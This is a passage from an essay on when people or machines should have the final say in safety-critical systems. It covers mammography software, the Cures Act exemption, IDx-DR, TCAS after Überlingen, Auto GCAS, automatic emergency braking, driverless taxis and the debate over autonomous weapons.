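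R2 Technology, a Californian company, applied for approval of its ImageChecker system in December 1997. An FDA advisory panel endorsed it unanimously (The Gray Sheet, *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*), and the agency approved it on 26 June 1998. In the company's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms, the software raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80% of cancers to almost 88%.

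### The reading procedure

Hardin's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (1999) described how the machine worked, and the FDA set out how the radiologist used it.

1. A technician feeds the X-ray films into a laser scanner, which turns them into digital images.
2. The software looks for two possible signs of cancer. It puts a triangle on clusters of three or more bright specks within about 2.5 millimetres, and an asterisk on suspicious masses. A set of four images takes about four minutes.
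3. The radiologist reads the original films in the usual way, without seeing the marks.
4. The radiologist then switches on the marks, which appear on monitors above the films.
5. The radiologist looks again at the marked places on the original films and decides whether any of them needs further tests.

The FDA's premarket approval record gives the software's purpose as "minimizing observational oversights". Developers and the trade press called software used this way a "second reader".

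Hologic, which later owned the software, told radiologists not to drop a finding just because the program had not marked it. Its *Understanding R2 ImageChecker* (2008) described the software as "a detection aid, not an interpretative aid" and compared it to a spellchecker. A radiologist who followed these instructions could only add to the list of suspicious places after seeing the marks.

This division of labour resembles Fitts's list. The computer does the repetitive searching, at which people tire, and the radiologist judges what the findings mean. William Sacks, a radiologist who reviewed devices for the FDA, called such software a subordinate aid in December 2002, according to the transcript of the FDA's *Radiological Devices Panel Meeting*. The software points out places to check, which he likened to asking "Have you looked here, here, and here", and the radiologist decides whether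 to act.

The procedure therefore assumes operator superiority in interpretation but not in vigilance, which was reasonable for the software of the time. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which the software detected 40 of 49 cancers and the radiologist 41. But the radiologists in that study dismissed 97.4% of the software's marks. If every mark had led to further tests, the clinic would have called back many healthy women.

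Accuracy may not have been the only consideration. Kunio Doi, who helped develop the algorithms behind ImageChecker, told Hardin that he had seen computer-aided diagnosis perform better than radiologists. He thought regulators could accept a device that gave a second opinion, but he said one that could determine whether a growth was malignant would enter "a delicate domain of physicians". He did not know what the FDA would think of such a device. His remark shows that one developer expected resistance from the profession, but it does not show that the FDA shared the profession's objections.

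### What happened in clinics

Few American clinics used the software until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it. Radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, published a large study of ImageChecker's effects in ordinary practice. The researchers collected 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 centres in three states, and used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven of the centres adopted ImageChecker during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after.

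*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with newer equipment. In the study, 271 radiologists at 66 centres read 495,818 digital mammograms with software and 129,807 without it from 2003 to 2009.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist called suspicious. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

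| | 1998–2002, before adoption | 1998–2002, after adoption | 2003–2009, without software | 2003–2009, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven centres in Fenton's study, radiologists raised more false alarms once they had the software, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The increase in sensitivity could have been due to chance, because only 156 women at those centres had cancer after the software arrived. Fenton's team estimated that detecting one additional cancer would lead to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies. Some of the additional cancers would be ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which are less dangerous than invasive cancer.

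If all errors count equally, the software failed the break-even condition at those centres. Giving more weight to missed cancers would favour the software only if radiologists had really found more cancers with it, which the study did not establish.

Lehman's team found that the software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or overall detection of cancer. The result was the same when they left out each radiologist's first year with the software, in case the radiologists were still learning. The false alarms that Fenton had found were largely gone. A follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, had already found that specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, with no change in sensitivity.

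In the 2015 study, 107 of the 271 radiologists had read some mammograms with the software and some without. They detected a smaller share of cancers with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup and the radiologists may have used the software on harder cases.

Some studies were favourable. A group led by Gromet found that the software increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), by Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, reported a randomised trial of 31,057 women in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, though the single reader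 recalled slightly more women. The trial had no group with one unaided reader, so it could not show how much of the result was due to the software.

### Weak software or poor use

The number of false marks is good evidence that the software was weak. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if it raised sensitivity by a fifth, as its strongest supporters believed, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on the mark for that cancer and dismiss the thousands of false ones.

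The software was also least helpful with the cancers that were hardest to see. In the 2003 experiment *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. The cases included 31 cancers that had appeared after an earlier mammogram was declared clear. On those earlier mammograms, the software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers classed as plain misses, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs. It also marked 82% of the cases without cancer. Using the software raised the radiologists' sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, but it also raised the share of women without cancer whom they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%.

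But weak software cannot easily explain a fall in sensitivity. A radiologist who reads the films properly before looking at the software's marks, and never withdraws a finding, cannot detect fewer cancers than before. If the decline among the 107 radiologists was real, some of them must have failed to follow this procedure. They may have read less carefully because they expected the software to catch what they missed, looked at the marks too early, or dropped findings that the software had not marked.

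An experiment cited by Lehman and colleagues supports the last of these explanations. Radiologists in the experiment were less likely to call a visible growth abnormal if the software had not marked it. Hologic's instructions were meant to prevent this form of automation bias, but neither large study recorded whether radiologists had followed them on each mammogram.

Researchers' tests of the software before and soon after its approval could have hidden this problem. In many early trials, a radiologist recorded an opinion, switched on the software's marks and then recorded a second opinion. Any cancer added at the second step counted as a gain. But if the radiologist had been less careful at the first step because help was coming, those gains would have included cancers the radiologist would otherwise have found without the software.

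Fenton suggested in a commentary that improvements in digital mammography could also have "swamped" any effect the software once had, according to Claire Pillar of HealthManagement.org.

Most likely, weak software and poor use both contributed and made each other worse. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks has good reason to dismiss the next one, even when it is right. A radiologist who relies on an absence of marks is relying on the software where it is weakest. The FDA was probably correct that radiologists judged mammograms better than the software did, but that did not guarantee that radiologists using the software would do better than radiologists working alone.

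By 2016, over 92% of American centres offering digital mammography had such software, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*. In 2020 the FDA moved it to a lower-risk class of device. The current rule, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, covers devices that are "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist". Unlike the EU's AI Act and the Pentagon's directive, it explicitly requires makers to test whether the device improves its users' performance. But the software had also done well in tests before its disappointing results in clinics, so a test helps only if the radiologists taking part behave as they would at work.

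### Section 3060 and the doctor's ability to check

Mammography software shows a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can see whether anything is there. Other programs recommend a drug or a diagnosis, and a doctor may be unable to tell how the program reached it. At the 1996 workshop, several participants wanted such programs to explain their decisions so that doctors could judge how reliable they were. Others replied that hard problems rarely have simple explanations and that doctors needed accuracy figures instead.

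Twenty years later Congress made the explanation a legal test. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which President Obama signed in December 2016, removes several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One of them is clinical decision support, software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

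- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

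A program that advises a lower dose of an antibiotic can be exempt from device regulation if it shows the doctor the patient's kidney test, the guideline and the calculation that links them, because the doctor can then check each step. If it supports the same advice with only a neural network's score, the doctor can only accept or reject the advice, so the program is still regulated as a device.

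Under this clause, the doctor's ability to check the software replaces a check by the FDA. The agency used a similar idea in a 1987 draft policy, which would have exempted some software from active regulation if it allowed for "competent human intervention" before it could affect a patient. Section 3060 is stricter because it also requires that the doctor be able to see the reasons for the software's recommendations.

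Earlier bills help explain why Congress wrote section 3060 this way. The SOFTWARE Act, which Representative Marsha Blackburn introduced in the House in 2013, would have exempted decision-support software from device regulation if its makers marketed it only to health care providers for use in health care settings and it did not act directly on the body. The bill did not require that providers be able to check the software's advice. In the Senate, Michael Bennet and Orrin Hatch promoted the MEDTECH Act, on which section 3060 is largely based, as a way to spare low-risk software the cost of regulation while leaving riskier products to the FDA.

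The main purpose was therefore deregulation, and the review condition limited how far it went. This history gives little sign that legislators had compared doctors with software and found the doctors better. They needed a way to identify low-risk programs, and a program seemed less risky if a doctor could catch its mistakes. This approach still relied on a modest form of the operator-superiority assumption, since the doctor only had to recognise bad reasoning.

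Congress trusted the doctor's review only partly. Section 3060 lets the FDA bring an exempted program back under regulation if the program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In deciding this, the agency must consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the program's advice. The health department must also report every two years on the risks and benefits of the exempted software.

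The test has an obvious weakness because it depends on what a doctor can check, not on how often the program is right. It may exempt an inaccurate program with clear reasons but not an accurate one that nobody can follow. A doctor may confirm that a program has applied a guideline correctly without noticing that the guideline is poor. The law does not require doctors to read the reasons, and a busy doctor may not. The test also favors simple formulas of the kind Meehl studied, which often need no correction from the professionals reviewing them.

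A defender can answer that an exemption needs a dividing line, and that opaque software is not banned. Its makers must instead satisfy the FDA, which can demand evidence of accuracy that a doctor at the bedside could not collect. The FDA has since issued guidance on how much a doctor must be able to see.

### IDx-DR and the missing reader

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Its users could not have checked its results themselves. Because it analyses images, it could not qualify for the exemption in section 3060. The FDA described it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

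A staff member in a family doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes with a special camera and sends the pictures to the program. If the pictures are good enough, the program reports whether it has detected more than mild retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist; if not, the patient should return for another test in 12 months. The program does not give the doctor a list of suspicious spots to examine.

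The company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, led the trial. His team enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the pictures had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, along with scans of the retina, and expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them. The readers could grade the images of 852 patients, and the program gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of them.

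| | Wisconsin readers found more than mild disease | Wisconsin readers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Program positive | 173 | 65 |
| Program negative | 25 | 556 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra patients likely to have the disease, and after they adjusted for this the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets they had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The margin of error for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target.

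The trial did not compare the program with ophthalmologists working in a clinic, so it did not prove that the program was better at diagnosis. The FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. For them, the relevant comparison was often between the program and no examination.

People exercised judgment at other points. Experts had defined the disease and graded the images used as the standard. They evaluated the program on 819 patients before its release instead of assessing each patient afterwards. The FDA restricted its use to adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and told doctors not to use it on certain patients, such as those with persistent vision loss. An automatic check of image quality rejected blurred images, which was part of the work a human reader would otherwise do.

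A person still examines the patients who test positive. In the trial, 65 of the 238 positive results were false alarms, which a specialist could correct at the next appointment. Nobody routinely checks the negative results. Of the 581 patients who tested negative, 25 had the disease, and in ordinary use they would have been told to come back in a year.

No specialist read the image, so someone else had to answer for the program's errors. Abràmoff said his company accepted liability for them and carried malpractice insurance, as a doctor would.

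## 2002 to 2026: safety systems allowed to overrule the operator

IDx-DR replaced a specialist's reading of an image, but doctors did not have to follow its result. Airline pilots must usually follow a collision-avoidance computer, even when an air traffic controller orders the opposite. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, strengthened its procedures on this point in 2003, after two crews over Germany responded differently to the same danger.

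### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them is on a collision course. It first alerts the crew to the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken command to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS does not move the controls, so the pilot has to switch off the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

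On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague was resting, which managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the on-screen conflict warning and the direct phone lines to neighbouring control centres. The controller was also using a second workstation to guide a delayed Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

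The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed the last 50 seconds:

- **50 seconds before:** TCAS alerts both crews to traffic.
- **43 seconds:** The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend, which takes him almost eight seconds.
- **36 seconds:** The Tupolev's crew starts to descend. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, whose captain complies.
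- **33 seconds:** The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb. The instructor in command answers that the controller "is guiding us down".
- **29 seconds:** The controller repeats his instruction, then places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right, though it is on the left.
- **22 seconds:** TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster, and they do.
- **13 seconds:** The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio. The controller, whom the Airbus is calling at the same time, does not hear.
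- **8 seconds:** TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev, which keeps descending.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

Simulations by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS commands accurately. The BFU thought that the controller's late instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not commanded the Boeing to descend as well.

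A rule putting controllers first would not have saved these aircraft, even if everyone had followed it. The controller had given the Boeing no instruction to descend or to stay level, so its crew would still have followed TCAS into the Tupolev's path. TCAS, by contrast, had given both crews compatible commands.

### The rule that put TCAS first

Pilots had conflicting guidance before the accident. The Tupolev's manual gave the highest priority to looking out for other aircraft and obeying controllers, and described TCAS as an additional aid. FlightGlobal reported that Russian procedure put the controller first, while European procedure put TCAS first. In a letter, ICAO (2002) reminded governments that it had circulated training guidance in 1997 under which pilots should follow TCAS in a conflict. But ICAO's main operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement".

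A similar conflict had nearly caused a much worse accident over Japan on 31 January 2001. A controller confused two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people in total and told the wrong one to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller although TCAS had commanded a climb. The jets missed each other, but the violent last-second manoeuvre injured 100 people.

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gave two reasons for strengthening the agency's procedures. First, a controller may not know that TCAS has issued a command, and so may contradict it. Second, the two aircraft receive complementary commands, so a pilot who does the opposite may steer into the other aircraft. Neither reason depends on the computer having better judgment in general. The BFU came closer to rejecting operator superiority outright. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision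 but wrote that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

A circular from Malaysia's aviation authority, CAAM, requires pilots to respond immediately to a command from the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also ranks the automated systems against one another, giving warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground precedence over TCAS.

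Pilots kept some discretion. The amended text of ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* still preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority", a phrase from the older version that the BFU later criticised in its 2004 report. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, is stricter. It recommends in *Follow the TCAS RA* that pilots be trained always to follow the command, even if they believe they can see the other aircraft. The Tupolev's navigator had thought the Boeing would pass beneath them.

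Giving the machine priority over the operator also makes its design faults more dangerous. TCAS could reverse its commands if one crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under conditions that the two descending aircraft did not meet. Eurocontrol found that a modification engineers had developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, and that the aircraft would have stayed far enough apart if the Boeing's crew had followed the new command. TCAS 7.1 later addressed the problem.

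### A fighter that pulls itself up

TCAS relies on the pilot to carry out its commands, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft itself. Older warning systems were no help to a pilot who had fainted or become disoriented.

1. The computer combines the fighter's position, speed and direction with a digital map of the terrain.
2. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, at about five times the force of gravity.
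3. It compares that escape path with the ground ahead, plus a safety margin.
4. When the escape path is about to touch the margin, it performs the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

A fighter diving at 50 degrees and 600 knots needs roughly 850 metres of height to pull out this way, and about 235 metres more for every second of delay. But the system waits until almost the last moment, because fighter pilots dive at the ground and fly close to it on purpose. If it intervened whenever the aircraft was low, it could disrupt an attack or manoeuvre that the pilot had under control, and pilots would switch it off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. By the time the system acts, a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up.

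According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. The pilot flies and the computer monitors, as Fitts's group had recommended, but this only partly reverses level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the pilot can still veto the computer's intervention.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is undated, so the total may now be higher. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those accidents.

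Counting a "save" means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) uses cockpit video to describe a case where that judgment is easy, because the unconscious pilot could not have recovered in time. The judgment is less certain when the pilot was awake. The count also does not show how often the system intervened needlessly.

Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft by itself, leaves the pilot more control. The trade magazine AIN (2026) reported that it first activated in service on 20 December 2025, after a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They could have taken over but chose to let the system land.

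### Automatic emergency braking

At 62 mph, a car covers about 42 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react, then needs roughly another 49 metres to stop on a dry road. A computer that brakes almost at once can therefore avoid some crashes that even a skilled driver cannot.

In November 2021 the US Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to set minimum standards for this technology. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted a rule in May 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The system must apply the brakes if the driver has not done so, or brake harder if the driver is braking too gently. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list the main requirements:

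- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph.
- It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

Harris and colleagues report NHTSA's estimate that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. According to SEMA News, which covers the car-parts industry, the standard does not let drivers turn the system off, except in limited police circumstances.

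Carmakers objected to the rule, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) granted parts of their petitions that November but left it largely intact. John Bozzella, president of their trade association, said the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

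On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in low light. Almost all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the delay would mostly affect how well it must work. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change.

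The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group said the decision was especially puzzling because the same department was speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

NHTSA has also asked for evidence about false alarms, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The break-even condition applies here too, except that the machine now corrects the person. If a system prevents one crash for every 20 needless stops, it reduces crashes overall as long as fewer than one in 20 of those stops causes a crash. A test of how reliably the car stops for a real obstacle doesn't measure how often it stops needlessly or how often those stops cause crashes.

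### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has to handle the whole journey. In California, its operator needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to use public roads and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles permits the cars first with a safety driver, then without one, and finally as a commercial service. The company must specify the roads and conditions the cars can handle, and keep a communication link with remote staff. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, remote staff can answer the software's queries about an unusual scene, but nobody approves each turn or stop.

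California can also withdraw its permission. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a crash, but a person who knew someone was under the car would have stayed put. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

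The best-known crash comparisons come from Waymo itself. In a 2025 paper, its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re had earlier compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

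These differences are large, and insurance claims offer a partial check on police reports, which miss many minor crashes. But Waymo took part in both studies and chose where its cars would drive. There is also less evidence on deaths. About 1.26 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. A record of no deaths over that distance would therefore prove little about fatal crashes.

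In June 2026 the federal regulator NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that people will never drive. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* confirms that this was only a proposal, although Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes the requirement as on its way out. The cars would still have to meet the existing limits on stopping distance, which cover whether a car can stop on command. NHTSA is developing separate standards for how well the cars drive in traffic.

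### Why targeting and diagnosis are harder

Each of the three safety systems deals with one well-defined danger and has only brief or partial control. Regulators will sometimes accept a much broader task, as they have with driverless taxis, if the operator can produce enough evidence and the permit limits where the cars go.

| | Narrow hazard | Too little time for a person | Measured performance | Limited authority |
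|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Yes | Often | Simulations and flight monitoring | One climb or descent |
| Auto GCAS | Yes | Yes | Flight tests and recorded saves | A few seconds of control |
| Emergency braking | Yes | Often | Standard tests | Brakes only |
| Driverless taxis | No | Sometimes | Crash rates | Whole journeys, within permitted areas |
| Choosing military targets | Rarely | Sometimes | Difficult in combat | An attack cannot be undone |
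| Medical diagnosis | For some screening | Rarely | Often possible | Depends on who acts on the result |

Another condition is agreement about the goal. A fighter pilot about to hit a mountain wants to avoid it, so Auto GCAS serves the pilot's purpose when it overrules the pilot's actions. Choosing a target involves deciding whom it is lawful and worthwhile to attack, and people may disagree about both. The enemy also tries to deceive the targeting system.

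Missile defence comes closest to meeting the conditions, and the Pentagon exempts some supervised weapons used for it from senior review. But a needless intervention by Auto GCAS usually does no more than annoy the pilot and lose some height, while mistaken Patriot launches in 2003 killed three allied airmen.

Diagnosis usually does not meet the urgency condition. A doctor with an hour to spare can order another test or ask a colleague, so the case for giving a program priority has to rest on accuracy rather than speed. IDx-DR had trial results for one disease, but a general diagnostic program would need evidence across many diseases and kinds of patient. Medicine already lets machines act alone when the danger is specific and immediate. An implanted defibrillator detects a life-threatening heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, without a doctor's approval.

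## 2012 to 2026: the Geneva debate on meaningful human control

Choosing whom to attack in war rarely meets the conditions under which regulators have let machines overrule people. In November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The ban would cover weapons that select and attack targets with nobody in the loop, as well as weapons with a person on the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter.

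Human Rights Watch based much of its case against autonomous weapons on human abilities that robots lack. In one example, a mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children were harmless, but a robot might detect only a person running towards it and two people with weapons. The group also argued that robots would not have the compassion that sometimes keeps soldiers from killing, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a robot's crimes.

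### The phrase and its first opponent

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that involved. In its view, a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. The group later said that control would require a predictable weapon, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a chance for someone to act in time, and a way to hold people to account.

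Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "effective", which would have judged control by its results, and to "appropriate", the Pentagon's word, which would have made it depend on context. A standard that does not depend on results can still require human control when a machine gets better results than people. But several of the campaigners' arguments for the standard did depend on results, and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already attacked those arguments.

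Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. A robot would feel no fear or desire for revenge. It could hold its fire when in doubt, because it would not need to protect itself. It also need not share the human tendency to fit new evidence to what people already expect, which Arkin thought had contributed to the Vincennes disaster.

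He designed software, which he called an "ethical governor", to check each attack before a robot carried it out:

1. The robot's targeting software proposes an attack.
2. The governor compares it with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on firing into a cemetery. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. The governor also blocks the attack unless some order or rule positively requires it.
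4. If the attack passes, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians. It refuses to fire if the harm would still be too great for the military gain.

Arkin tested the design only in simulation. Its main weakness is that the governor depends on descriptions from the robot's sensors and recognition software. If they label a farmer with a spade as a fighter with a rifle, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still approve an unlawful killing.

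Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who debated Arkin at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in 2014, pressed this point. The laws of war define a civilian largely as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer little to encode. Arkin accepted that the technology was not ready and wanted a moratorium until robots could meet the standard, whereas Human Rights Watch wanted a permanent ban. He expected robots to be used alongside soldiers in narrow tasks such as clearing buildings.

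### Which arguments would survive a better machine

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) groups the usual arguments for human control under safety, precision, responsibility and dignity. Only some of these arguments fail if machines come to outperform people.

| Argument for human control | Does it survive a machine that makes fewer mistakes? |
|---|---|
| People are better at telling civilians from fighters | No |
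| People are better at weighing civilian harm against military gain | No |
| People can show mercy where the law permits killing | Only if nobody can build equal restraint into the machine |
| Someone must answer for the attack | Yes |
| A machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity | Yes |

The claim about telling civilians from fighters is the plainest form of the operator-superiority assumption. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, disputes it in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying explosives. Any white van could be harmless, so they look for clues in its movements, timing and departures from local habits. Santoro argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. He adds that a tired soldier with seconds to decide is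 unlikely to do better than a model trained on extensive data, even when the situation is too new for the model.

Suppose 4,000 white vans pass through a city and one in 200 is dangerous. A soldier who recognises 90% of the dangerous vans and wrongly suspects 5% of the harmless ones would pick out 18 dangerous vans and 199 harmless ones. A program that recognises 95% and wrongly suspects 2% would pick out 19 dangerous vans and about 80 harmless ones. The program is better on both counts, but about four out of five vans it picks out are harmless. Attacking every van picked out would be indefensible, whether the soldier or the program chose them. The main treaty on protecting civilians requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, and a soldier can often stop a van and search it.

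Santoro answers that commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian deaths, when they design the system and write its rules. This deals well with the arithmetic, since they could forbid attacks on this evidence altogether. It works less well against an enemy who learns what the program looks for and switches to ambulances. His argument also assumes that the operator knows no more than the system, which is not true of a soldier who has just spoken to the driver. So the argument from better recognition is a reason to keep a person in the loop wherever tests have not shown the machine to be more reliable in comparable conditions, but it cannot justify a permanent requirement.

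Mercy is harder to measure. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, recalls in his book *Army of None* that a girl of about five or six walked around his sniper team in Afghanistan, apparently scouting for the Taliban. He writes that the law would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team considered it. A robot built only to follow the law might have fired. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but someone would have to anticipate each such case. Soldiers' feelings can lead them to spare someone they could lawfully kill, but also to take revenge, as Arkin's survey suggests.

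The argument from dignity does not depend on people being better than machines at anything. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked in 2013 whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they complied with the law and saved lives overall. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) makes a similar case for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It appeared on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

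Davidovic tests the dignity argument with two cases. In one, an operator picks out a man in enemy territory who is approaching a friendly base in enemy uniform with a rocket launcher. In the other, the operator tells an automated defence system to attack anyone in that area who meets the same description, and the system finds the man. Davidovic sees no moral difference if the evidence is equally good and the system works equally well. Ordinary artillery raises a similar problem for the argument. A gunner who shells a trench from twenty miles away knows nothing about the people in it, and few campaigners think the laws of war should forbid this.

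A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner's commander chose to attack that trench, whereas the automated system selects which people to kill and which to spare. That difference is real, but it may not matter to the person in the trench. Insisting on it could also lead to more civilian deaths if the machine makes fewer mistakes. The argument is most convincing as a reason to ban weapons that select human beings as targets. Because it concerns the dignity of the people targeted, it offers little reason to put a person in charge of a weapon that attacks only radars.

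### Control without a person at the trigger

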